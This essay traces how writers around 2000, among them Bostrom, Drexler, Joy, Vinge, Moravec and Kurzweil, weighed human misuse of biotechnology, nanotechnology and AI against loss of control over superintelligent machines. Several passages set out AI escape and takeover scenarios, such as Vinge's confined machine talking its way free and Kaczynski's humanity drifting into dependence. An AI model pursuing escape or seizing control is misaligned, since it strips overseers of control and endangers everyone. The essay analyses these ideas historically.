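# Human misuse in technology-risk writing around 2000, and why later AI-risk writing ranked it lower

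## What writers feared in the late 1990s, and the terms they used

Around the year 2000, a small number of engineers, computer scientists and philosophers were writing about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence as possible causes of human extinction. They mostly treated the three technologies together, and they had two rather different worries. One was that some person or government would use the new knowledge to kill on an enormous scale. The other was that people would build machines more capable than themselves and then fail to make those machines do what they wanted.

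In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He listed ways people might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, by which he meant a mind far beyond the best human minds, given mistaken goals by its makers. He offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. Over the next two decades, writers on advanced AI reversed the order, ranking the danger from the machine itself first and the danger from malicious people some way below. Bostrom's own 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, is mostly about the machine. The reason for the change isn't obvious, since there were still malicious people and the tools of biology had become cheaper.

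### Misuse, accident and the control problem

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with a technology that works as they intend. Bostrom's example from biology is a tyrant, terrorist or "lunatic" who makes a virus with a high death rate and a latency long enough for it to spread far before anyone notices it.

An accident is unintended harm from a technology that fails or spreads out of control. Bostrom pointed to Australian researchers who altered the mousepox virus, hoping to make a contraceptive for mice, and instead produced a strain with 100% mortality. The strain didn't affect humans, but a similar accident with smallpox would have been much more dangerous.

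The control problem is how to ensure that a machine far more capable than people does what its makers intend. Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked along with everyone else. The harm comes from a machine pursuing the wrong goal very competently. This isn't misuse, because nobody intends harm, and it isn't much like an ordinary accident, because nothing has broken.

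It also matters which technology people misuse. Someone can release an engineered virus or a nanotechnological weapon without using AI. In AI misuse, the AI itself is the instrument. Bostrom described one such case, well below the top of his list, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the whole future by choosing the machine's goals. The group has solved the control problem, since the machine does exactly what they want, and everyone else suffers as a result. The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015), an article about Bostrom, asked who would decide what such an AI does, and who would benefit, if people learned to control it. Using an AI system to help design a virus, which combines the two kinds of misuse, is now a standard worry but hardly figured in the writing of 2000.

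### Where the phrase "control problem" came from

The idea that machines might take control is much older than the terms writers used for it in the late 1990s. In a 1951 radio broadcast, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, Alan Turing called the prospect of thinking machines "remote" but not astronomically so, and said that if they came we should expect them to take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that line in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

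It is unclear who first applied the term "control problem" to AI. Engineers had long used it for the task of controlling any system, from a thermostat to a rocket, so there may be no clear first use. In the early 2000s, the closest thing to a name for the problem was "Friendly AI", which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used for AI designed to have, and keep, goals that are good for people.

Bostrom made "the control problem" standard in 2014, when he gave it a chapter of *Superintelligence*. For him, the term covered both limiting what a machine can do, such as by cutting it off from the outside world, and shaping its goals. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* shows that this usage settled. It describes one of Bostrom's proposals as "an approach to the control problem" and cites his page numbers.

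Another term soon came into use alongside "control problem". Arbital's *AI alignment* objects that "control problem" can sound adversarial, and credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with coining "value alignment problem" for the main part of the task, matching an AI's preferences to human ones. "Alignment" has since largely replaced "control problem", though Russell returned to "control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Applying the phrase "control problem" to a text from 1993 or 2002 is therefore an anachronism, but a fairly harmless one, because writers then described the same problem in other terms.

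### Drexler's replicators

Much of what people feared from nanotechnology goes back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed what he later called molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom with molecular machines. The central machine, the "assembler", would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position until they bonded, and then fetch the next ones. In the popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit described the technology as an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, shrunk a million times and running a million times faster. Nobody has built such a system, and some prominent chemists have doubted that anyone can.

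An assembler that can make another assembler is a replicator. Drexler supposed that a replicator takes a thousand seconds to copy itself, and that each copy then does the same. Their number would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. On his figures, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in under two days if they didn't run out of raw material first.

The whole argument about accidents depends on that "if". A replicator in a sealed vat would soon run out of material, but one outdoors that could feed on living things would have the biosphere to consume. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the subject, reprints the passage in which Drexler described this. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants, and that tough omnivorous "bacteria" could blow about like pollen and "reduce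 the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem, and many readers remembered nothing else from Drexler's book.

Drexler gave more of "Engines of Destruction", his chapter on danger, to what governments might do deliberately. Devastating the planet with nuclear weapons takes rare isotopes and a great deal of special hardware, while a replicator would need only common elements, and in principle one speck would be enough to start with. A state with assemblers could also build an ordinary arsenal extremely quickly, or make programmable "germs" that attack only the targets it chose. Drexler saw AI as a tool of the state too. He thought nanomachines and AI systems would be more useful to a tyrant than bombs, because a bomb can only blow things up, while these could help to infiltrate a country and govern it. Rulers have always needed their subjects as workers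 and soldiers, but once machines could do that work, a state might get rid of its people. So the early literature did contain some discussion of AI misuse, in Drexler's 1986 account, although there it is hard to separate from the misuse of nanotechnology, since the same government has both.

Drexler was fairly calm about accidents. He accepted that some accidents with replicators would be too harmful to allow even once, but he thought careful, highly redundant engineering could prevent them. The 1991 book gives the fuller argument in a chapter on accidents and abuse, which is also on the Foresight Institute's site. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit argued that for gray goo to escape by mistake, someone would first have to design a replicator the size of a bacterium that could eat almost anything and survive almost anywhere, with only a timer or similar safeguard to stop it. Then the safeguard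 would have to fail. They compared this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch, where the explosion could be called an accident but the mistake was installing the dynamite.

Engineers would also have little reason to make a replicator able to live in the wild. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, whom the three authors quoted, pointed out that bacteria, to live independently, have to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds for themselves. A replicator in a factory can be simpler and faster because its parts are supplied. If its designers also make it depend on chemicals that don't occur in nature, it can't survive outside. The three authors observed that although machines crash by accident, they don't gain complicated new abilities that way, because such abilities take years of research aimed at producing them.

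This seems right, but only for people who don't want a weapon. Someone who does want one can pay for the years of research. The three authors doubted that even an army would have much use for a device that eats everything, but they expected other abuses, such as a government going from a working prototype of a weapon to mass production within days. They still wrote, "The chief danger of nanotechnology isn't accidents, but abuse", and their answer to whether people could keep the peace with such weapons around was "an apprehensive maybe".

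They worried first about governments. Terrorism, they wrote, was "not an immediate concern". Nerve gas is not difficult to make, yet no terrorist had destroyed a city with it, so they saw little reason to expect terrorists to attempt nanotechnology, which would be much harder. In the longer term, they thought that if anyone were free to build anything, somebody would eventually use the growing stock of published designs to make a dangerous replicator, "if only out of sheer spite". Regulation could delay this, perhaps for a long time. Their evidence about nerve gas later weakened. They had associated the weapon with states, but in 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway, although the attack came nowhere near destroying the city. By 2002 Bostrom was writing about a single "person of malicious intent".

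Drexler came to regret that the accident had become known as "grey goo". He wrote in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* that the scenario would have had a lower profile if people had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had sooner described desktop factories with a fan and small rubber feet, instead of anything that suggested swarms of tiny bugs. He repeated that the chief danger lay in what people choose to do with powerful technologies.

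### Vinge, Leslie and Moravec

Drexler had also expected machines of superhuman intelligence, and believed that people could use them safely by building rules into them or confining them physically. Vinge disagreed in the 1993 essay. He expected such machines within thirty years (he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030) and thought confinement hopeless. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also free them. He thought rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competitors would build the more able one. Laws against building such machines would, he argued, only ensure that someone else built them first.

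The danger Vinge described was loss of control, and his account leaves little room for misuse. He wrote that a superhumanly intelligent machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. Misuse requires a tool, so if Vinge was right, a malicious owner would be in the same position as a kind one, and it would matter much less who built the machine. He did allow for other routes to superhuman intelligence, including the enhancement of individual people, and mentioned in passing a reviewer's worry about a "rather sinister elite" there.

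In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie surveyed nuclear war, germ warfare, pollution, asteroids, physics experiments, nanotechnology and intelligent computers, and put the chance that humanity would die out within five centuries at about 30 percent. He stressed the total risk more than any single weapon or machine, and his main addition was the "doomsday argument". If humanity is going to last a very long time, nearly everyone who ever lives will live later than we do, and it is odd to find ourselves so early. It would be less odd if humanity were going to end fairly soon, so we should think an early end more likely than we otherwise would. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but did not apply to our actual situation. Even where it works, it raises the estimate for extinction in general, without showing whether a terrorist or a badly programmed machine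 is more likely to cause it.

Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist of the time, stressed competition. In *Robot* (1999) he compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which died out within a few thousand years after slightly more efficient mammals arrived from the north. In a completely free market, robotic industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments might hold this off for a long while by taxing the robots to support people, but in the end the robots would succeed us. In this account the robots displace people because they are better at business, even if nobody means any harm and the robots' goals are not faulty.

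In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, recalled trying out passages from Moravec's book on his friends. The passages reminded him of a novel he had read almost twenty years before, in which a molecular biologist goes mad with grief and makes a plague.

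## Bill Joy's argument about knowledge-enabled mass destruction

The novel was Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, in which the biologist uses the disease, which kills widely but selectively, to avenge the murder of his family. Joy discussed this fictional killer alongside a real one, Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician who spent 17 years bombing people he associated with modern technology. Kaczynski killed three of them and badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski hadn't been a molecular biologist, and much of his essay explains why he thought this luck wouldn't last.

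The essay had a very large audience for its subject. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and Wired, which published the essay, was best known for its enthusiasm about digital technology. Wired's editors noted in July's letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

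### From rare materials to copied knowledge

Joy began with the weapons of the twentieth century. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needed closely guarded information and raw materials that hardly anyone could get. Biological and chemical weapons didn't require such rare materials, but making them usually took a large programme. In practice, this left the worst weapons to governments, of which there are fewer than two hundred.

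He then claimed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, or GNR, would remove these obstacles. People would not need large facilities or rare materials; "knowledge alone" would let them use the technologies. Knowledge is also much harder to contain than plutonium, because it doesn't have to be mined or refined and people can share it without losing it. Joy expected commerce to spread this knowledge further. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR to sell and saw no profit in publicizing the dangers.

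Joy's next premise was that an engineered organism or a molecular machine, unlike a bomb that explodes once, might copy itself, so a small release could do enormous harm without any further work by the person responsible. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks and had seen messages multiply out of control. He thought that this could at worst disable a machine or stop a network, while replicators in the physical world could do much more damage.

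Joy concluded that the power to kill on a vast scale would pass from states to individuals and small groups. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", or KMD, and wrote of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". KMD is mainly the misuse of biology and nanotechnology, although Joy usually mentioned accidents alongside misuse.

The conclusion depends on both premises. If knowledge spreads but each person can do only limited harm, the result is more crime, a familiar problem. If a weapon can replicate but only a superpower can build it, the problem is much the same as with nuclear weapons. Joy's argument also requires that some of the people who gain this ability want mass death, which the essay illustrates with Kaczynski and Herbert's biologist.

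The weakest premise in Joy's argument is probably that knowledge alone is enough to enable mass destruction. A person can read a laboratory procedure in an afternoon and then fail at it for months, because much of what an experienced biologist knows is not written down. Joy didn't distinguish written instructions, which are easy to copy, from practical skill, which mostly isn't. Researchers didn't run trials to measure how much the difference matters until many years later.

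### How well the argument fits each technology

Genetics fits Joy's argument best, because organisms already replicate, so a genetic engineer doesn't have to invent replication, and because the tools were quickly becoming cheaper in 2000. The historian George Dyson, whom Joy had quoted, wrote to Wired that making designer organisms would soon no longer take millions of dollars, and that a few credit cards and accounts with suppliers might be enough. People could already order DNA by telephone for a dollar a base. But Dyson's example requires more than knowledge, because a supplier has to agree to sell the DNA.

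Joy worried about modified crops and about people redesigning themselves into unequal species, but he said his main concern about genetics was that someone might make a "White Plague", whether for an army, in a terrorist attack or by accident. At least one correspondent ranked the three technologies similarly. Rich Gold, a research manager at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, told Wired that nanotechnology was 30 to 50 years away and that robots worried him less, but that people should treat genetic engineering as about as dangerous as plutonium.

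For nanotechnology, the argument depends on assemblers, machines that nobody had built. If they were in common use, a would-be killer might need only a design, which is an ordinary computer file. Until then, he would need to invent an assembler, which the best laboratories in the world had failed to do. Joy had lost interest in nanotechnology around 1990, after physicists persuaded him that it might not work, at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy reread Drexler, found some of his safeguards naive, and predicted that the breakthrough to assemblers would probably come within 20 years.

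The self-replicating machines Joy anticipated didn't come, and his inference from molecular electronics was shaky even then. Molecular electronics uses single molecules as parts of a circuit, and such a circuit doesn't build anything, let alone a copy of itself. Joy did make a useful point about motive. Because a nanotechnological weapon could be selective, killing only in one region or only people with certain genes, its user wouldn't have to be suicidal. More people might therefore be tempted to use one than would want to destroy the biosphere.

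Robotics fits the argument about knowledge-enabled mass destruction worst, because building a robot takes manufactured parts as well as knowledge. Joy thought that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that an intelligent robot might then be possible. From there he saw "only a small step" to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself. He put robots on the list mainly because he expected them to replicate. When he explained what he feared from them, he didn't describe a lone murderer who learns how to build robots and sends them out to kill.

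### Robots as successors, and the Kaczynski passage

In that story, people build intelligent machines for good reasons, to do their work or to escape death, and the machines replace them. Joy took the idea of competition from Moravec and found Kurzweil's alternative, in which people move their minds into machines, hardly more comforting. He thought a robotic existence would be so unlike a human one that the robots would "in no sense be our children". His own work also made him doubtful, because he had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with only partial success, and believed that engineers tend to overestimate how well they can design things. This comes fairly close to the control problem, though Joy didn't explain how a machine might end up with the wrong goals.

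Joy had begun to worry about these dangers in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference and received part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It included a long passage about the future of intelligent machines, and a reader did not learn until the next page that Kaczynski had written it. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane", but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and quoted it in full.

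Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists succeed in making machines that do everything better than people can. People might then let the machines make all the decisions. They would rely on machines for one decision after another because the results were better, until society had become too complicated for people to run. They could then no longer turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide". He didn't expect the machines to seize power or people to hand it over knowingly. The scenario involves no misuse, and nothing has to go wrong with the machines.

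Kaczynski also considered the possibility that people would keep control of the machines. An ordinary man might still control his own car or computer, he wrote, but a tiny elite would control the large systems, and it would have no use for anyone else because machines would do all the work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity. A more humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until everyone else died out. Kaczynski thought even a kindly elite would reduce people to something like domestic animals, giving them hobbies to fill their time and "treatment" if they were dissatisfied.

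This is a fairly complete scenario of AI misuse, since the machines do exactly what their owners want. It resembles Drexler's worry about a state that no longer needs its subjects. Yet Joy described the whole passage as a warning about unintended consequences, and compared it to doctors' overuse of antibiotics, which had led to resistant bacteria. The comparison suits a society that drifts into dependence on its machines, but not an elite that decides to kill everyone else. A great many people read the misuse scenario in 2000, but Joy's argument made little use of it.

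It is also hard to guard against KMD and the ruthless elite at the same time. KMD is dangerous because too many people have the power to kill. A government could reduce that danger by confining the knowledge to a few trusted institutions, but the people who ran them would then become an elite, with too few people controlling the machines. Some of Joy's first readers saw this problem. Tom Cantlon, a computer consultant, asked in his letter to Wired who would get to decide, and Peter Trei, a software engineer at RSA Security, predicted that people who wanted to centralize power and restrict privacy would cite the essay.

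### How the number of capable people affects the risk

Joy gave no numbers for KMD. The calculation below isn't his, but it illustrates why the number of people matters so much to his argument.

Suppose that N people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that one particular person causes no catastrophe that year is 1 − p, and the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is therefore

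1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the chance that any one capable person causes mass destruction in a given year, p, is one in a million. If 100 people have the ability, the yearly risk is about 0.01%. With 100,000 people it is about 9.5%, and with 1,000,000 it is about 63%, even though p has not changed. The risk also accumulates over time, so with 100,000 capable people it reaches about 63% after ten years. To keep the yearly risk near 1% with a million capable people, p would have to be about one in a hundred million.

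The model leaves out most of what would determine the risk in practice. N should count only the people who could succeed, who are far fewer than those who could find the instructions. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, the yearly risk of a successful attack is 63% if every attempt works, but about 1% if only one in a hundred does. The police might also catch some of the plotters first, and a good vaccine might reduce a catastrophe to a bad outbreak. People with the necessary training may also be less inclined to mass murder than the general population, or more closely watched by their colleagues.

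The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose that nobody wants to attack in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth a violent movement raises everyone's probability to one in 100,000. The average p is still one in a million, but with a million capable people the long-run risk is about 10% a year instead of 63%, because the attacks are concentrated in the bad years. A bad year would probably have about ten attacks, which might be much harder to survive than one. Real attackers may also pool their skills, as members of Aum Shinrikyo did, but the model can't represent this because it treats everyone as acting alone.

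Joy's remaining point is that if malice stays constant while the number of people capable of mass destruction rises, the risk rises unless something else improves about as fast. Defence is one candidate, but Joy thought it would fail.

### Why Joy rejected shields

Joy's example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had heard some of the discussions. Clarke thought a local defence, built at vast expense, might let through only a few percent of the missiles, but he called the idea of a national umbrella "nonsense". Letting through a few percent of replicators would be even worse, since a single one could multiply.

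Drexler had proposed protecting the biosphere from dangerous replicators with a shield of nanomachines that would act as an artificial immune system. Joy objected that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could stop this one from attacking the biosphere. He extended the objection to genetics and robotics in a couple of sentences, asserting that defences couldn't be ready in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as having none.

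Joy's case against defences is the weakest part of the essay, and the part Kurzweil chose to attack. The comparison with autoimmune disease is a reasonable criticism of a shield made of replicators, but most defences against disease don't replicate. Vaccines can have side effects, and vaccine research can produce knowledge useful for weapons, but neither comes close to destroying the biosphere. Better ventilation in public buildings is safer still. Joy may have been right that such measures would come too late, but he gave no evidence about how long they would take.

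Joy also considered and rejected leaving Earth, because most people would have to stay behind and those who left would probably take their problems with them.

### Relinquishment

Joy considered "relinquishment" the only realistic alternative. People would give up developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This follows fairly directly from his premises, because if a killer needs only knowledge, then knowledge is the only thing left to control. Joy knew how unwelcome the proposal would be to scientists, and he himself called open access to information a bedrock value of his society.

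Joy drew his main lesson from the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos had set out to build it before Hitler did, and when Germany surrendered, some of them thought the work should stop. Joy thought it continued mostly because the first test was so near. After the war Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory, helped draft a plan to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency. The version that reached the United Nations in 1946 failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Joy concluded that people should decide what to give up before the technology exists.

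Joy's example of successfully giving up a dangerous technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Joy explained that these weapons took an enormous effort to create but were then easy to copy and might reach hostile states or terrorists, so the United States would create a threat to itself by continuing. This is an early version of the KMD argument, with a government doing the difficult part and less capable people copying the result. International treaties against biological weapons followed in 1972 and against chemical weapons in 1993, and Joy hoped that countries would get into the habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

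Joy admitted that it would be difficult to verify whether people had really stopped. Nuclear technology had been comparatively easy to monitor because tests are conspicuous, radioactivity is measurable, and military work was reasonably separate from civilian work. With GNR, the same laboratory might make a medicine or a weapon. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies and their computer networks, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Joy suggested new protections for intellectual property so that companies could be open, and an oath for scientists, who would need the courage to report their colleagues. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, published in The Register at the time, called the inspections not very practical but found the intellectual property idea interesting.

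It is also unclear what Joy wanted people to stop doing. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos made this complaint in a reply summarized in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He argued that people can't agree even with hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge in advance which technologies to forgo. This seems a bit too strong, because a laboratory can decline to make a virus deadlier without anyone judging biotechnology as a whole. But Joy never listed the experiments or designs he would forbid, and without a list an inspector wouldn't know what to look for. He went on to speak about the subject at least once a week, according to Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000), a newspaper article written ahead of one of the talks. Dixon too found little practical advice beyond relinquishment itself.

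### The treaty that Joy took as his model

Joy wanted "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons", but on a much larger scale. The treaty he took as his model, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, had no such regime. According to CISSM, a security studies research centre at the University of Maryland, an earlier British draft had provided for on-site inspections and banned research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, which prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. Relinquishment needed these two provisions most, because Joy wanted to limit the search for knowledge and to check that people complied.

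According to CISSM, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, and was in violation from the day the treaty came into force in 1975. NDU Press (2016), the publisher of the US National Defense University, described the expanded programme as an effort to use new genetic engineering methods to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas later wrote a very long account of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises their book, describes the programme as by far the largest of its kind ever and says it continued in Russia at least into the 1990s.

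Joy could have known the main facts. Russian President Boris Yeltsin had publicly admitted the violation in 1992, eight years before the essay appeared, but Joy didn't mention it.

Whether Russia ever stopped is still disputed. Arms Control Today (2005) reported an American charge that it was maintaining an offensive programme, and the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) repeated the accusation. The Washington Times (2025) quoted it as saying that the programme had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. These are the claims of a rival government, and after Vladimir Putin came to power senior Russian officials denied even the Soviet violation. Without inspections, other countries have trouble settling the matter. The treaty also allows defensive research, which the State Department suggested in 2005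 Russia was using as cover. Joy had foreseen this kind of difficulty, writing that verification is hardest where forbidden work looks like legitimate work.

When Joy wrote, negotiators were trying to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The treaty still has no such system, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, which also lists Iraq under Saddam Hussein among the violators. Its members agreed to meet in Geneva for three days each year from 2023 to 2026, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

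The Soviet violation seriously undermines Joy's hope of building on the treaty, but it does less to undermine the American decision, his "shining example" of relinquishment. If the United States gave up the weapons because others might copy them, the decision made sense even if the Soviet Union cheated. The United States also sacrificed relatively little, since it kept its nuclear weapons and didn't have to give up a profitable industry. Giving up much of biotechnology would be a far greater sacrifice.

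The Soviet programme is also weak evidence against Joy's view that knowledge alone would soon be enough for mass destruction. Engineering germs for war was the work of a superpower with an enormous programme, and Joy thought resources on that scale would no longer be needed. The evidence is only weak because the methods of the 1970s and 1980s were much cruder than those of 2000. But the programme does show that a state had begun misusing genetic engineering well before Joy warned about it.

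### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Bob Metcalfe, inventor of the Ethernet networking system, replied in Wired that of course there were brakes, and that he more often wondered where the gas pedals were. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, developed this idea into the best-known reply to Joy's essay.

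Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of "tunnel vision" for looking at where a technology might lead and forgetting the people who would regulate it, protest against it or refuse to buy it. They recalled the futurists who had promised a nuclear power plant in every home. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they added that as late as 1974 some experts had expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. Technical problems, protest and regulation had kept the actual number to around 100. Genetically modified food had met similar resistance. The company that licensed StarLink, an engineered corn, had earned less than a million dollars from it and was facing costs of hundreds of millions after the corn was found where it wasn't supposed to be.

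They also thought Joy skipped some very large steps, and said futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 … a million". In their view, genetic engineering is a long way from a "white plague", and molecules that copy themselves in a test tube are even further from a species of robots.

These brakes are a weak answer to KMD because they mostly work on companies. A boycott or a falling share price can stop a business from selling a product, but neither affects someone who wants to kill people and isn't selling anything. Brown and Duguid knew they were answering a different fear. They read Joy as worried less about technologies falling into malicious hands than about technologies getting "out of hand altogether". Joy gave some basis for this reading when he said that destructive self-replication "most of all" should give people pause. But he also said that the greatest danger lay in putting such accidents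 and abuses within the reach of individuals, and Brown and Duguid offered little in reply to that. In a footnote, they granted that people like Kaczynski, who cut themselves off from others, can be a serious threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy claimed that such people could soon threaten society as a whole.

Two of their points do apply to deliberate attacks. They argued that scientists in connected laboratories are always watching one another's work, which makes it harder to release something in secret and helps others prepare countermeasures. This is plausible for a lone scientist, but the Soviet programme employed many scientists who saw one another's work, and its leaders kept it going for decades through deception.

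Brown and Duguid's other point was that an organism replicates only where conditions suit it. A virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts, and people can organize against it, as they have with sanitary codes and disease tracking. So they thought the gap between a terrible attack and the end of society was much larger than Joy supposed. This seems right, and KMD as Joy defined it could happen many times over without human extinction. But the argument about efficient viruses relies on natural selection, which over time favours strains that keep their hosts alive long enough to spread. An attacker doesn't care whether his virus lasts, and might give it the long latency that Bostrom described.

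The reply's discussion of robots has held up less well. It reported that experts at a conference in 2000 had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. Brown and Duguid thought robots were held back because they couldn't learn or hold a conversation, and machines have since become quite good at both.

Joy and his critics Brown and Duguid were closer on remedies than their tone suggests. Brown and Duguid described Joy's solution as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, but he had also called for treaties, inspections and a wide public discussion. They wanted "radically new institutions" and praised him for raising the alarm. They observed that warnings like Malthus's prediction of famine can prompt people to prevent what is predicted. They added that exaggerated warnings can also do harm, since Malthus's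 arithmetic had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

### More on whether anyone would agree

Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of a group of technological optimists in California, thought relinquishment was unworkable and immoral. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he pointed out that Joy's plan relied on six billion people agreeing to give up technologies that could bring them cures, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He put the chance of global relinquishment at "practically zero". Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, made a similar argument in a letter to Wired. He doubted that people would ever agree to relinquishment without a disaster first, and thought that only an intrusive worldwide tyranny could seriously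 delay the technologies.

Joy partly conceded this. He wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species" on what we wanted, and that an arms race over GNR was perhaps the greatest risk of all. His premises make the problem worse than it was with nuclear weapons. If one person is enough to cause a catastrophe, relinquishment seems necessary but is extraordinarily hard to achieve, because nearly everyone has to comply, including people who sign no treaties.

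More went further and argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible people would give up the most powerful tools and leave them to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they would have the best defences. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) likewise considered the technologies inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight.

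In the illustration with N and p, partial relinquishment cuts the number of capable people from a million to 100,000 and the yearly risk from 63% to 9.5%. This assumes that the people who give up the technology are as dangerous as those who keep it, but More argues that they are less dangerous. The 900,000 who obey the rules may be the ones who would never have attacked anyone, in which case the risk would barely change and the world would lose their help with defence.

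Joy's account of the American decision offers a fairly good answer to More, although Joy didn't direct it at him. Responsible laboratories matter because they do the difficult work first, and less responsible people then copy it. If the leading laboratories never work out how to make a disease deadlier, a lone attacker has to work it out himself, and most can't. In the model, N stays small because there is no such knowledge to spread. This answer works best for knowledge that has few peaceful uses and that rivals aren't about to discover anyway. More has the stronger case for knowledge that is also needed to make medicines. More also thought it "ethically appalling" to withhold treatments from billions of sick people to avoid a danger of unknown size. Joy accepted that genetic engineering might cure most diseases, but he never said how he would weigh those cures against the danger.

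More also ranked the dangers, which few other critics did. In May 2000, he declined to discuss genetic engineering because he regarded it as "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. He thought runaway AI had received less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because it seemed further off with every step forward, and he called for more thought about how to limit it. He gave no reason for ranking genetic engineering so low, although Joy had chosen an engineered plague as his main concern with genetics a month earlier.

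## Kurzweil's reply: defences that keep pace with attackers

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose manuscript had started Joy worrying, took genetic engineering much more seriously than More did. In *Promise and Peril*, his reply of October 2000, Kurzweil accepted nearly all the dangers Joy described and expected them to arrive in order, starting with designer pathogens made in college laboratories. Self-replicating nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two. People who survived both would have to live with robots more intelligent than themselves, and he asked who could count on those robots to stay friendly. Despite his reputation as an optimist, he often ended up defending Joy in debates against people who thought the technologies impossible.

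This sequence lists the dangers in the order they were expected to arrive. The misuse of biology comes first because biology was furthest advanced, and a reader could accept the sequence while thinking the robots at the end were by far the worst danger. Kurzweil came close to saying that robots were the worst danger five years later.

Kurzweil had worried about engineered diseases since the mid-1980s. He left the subject out of his first book, he recalled in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), because he didn't want to hear on the radio one day that a killer had got the idea from him. Critics then complained that he ignored the pitfalls of technology. By 1997 the film *Outbreak* and similar publicity had made the danger familiar, so he discussed it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

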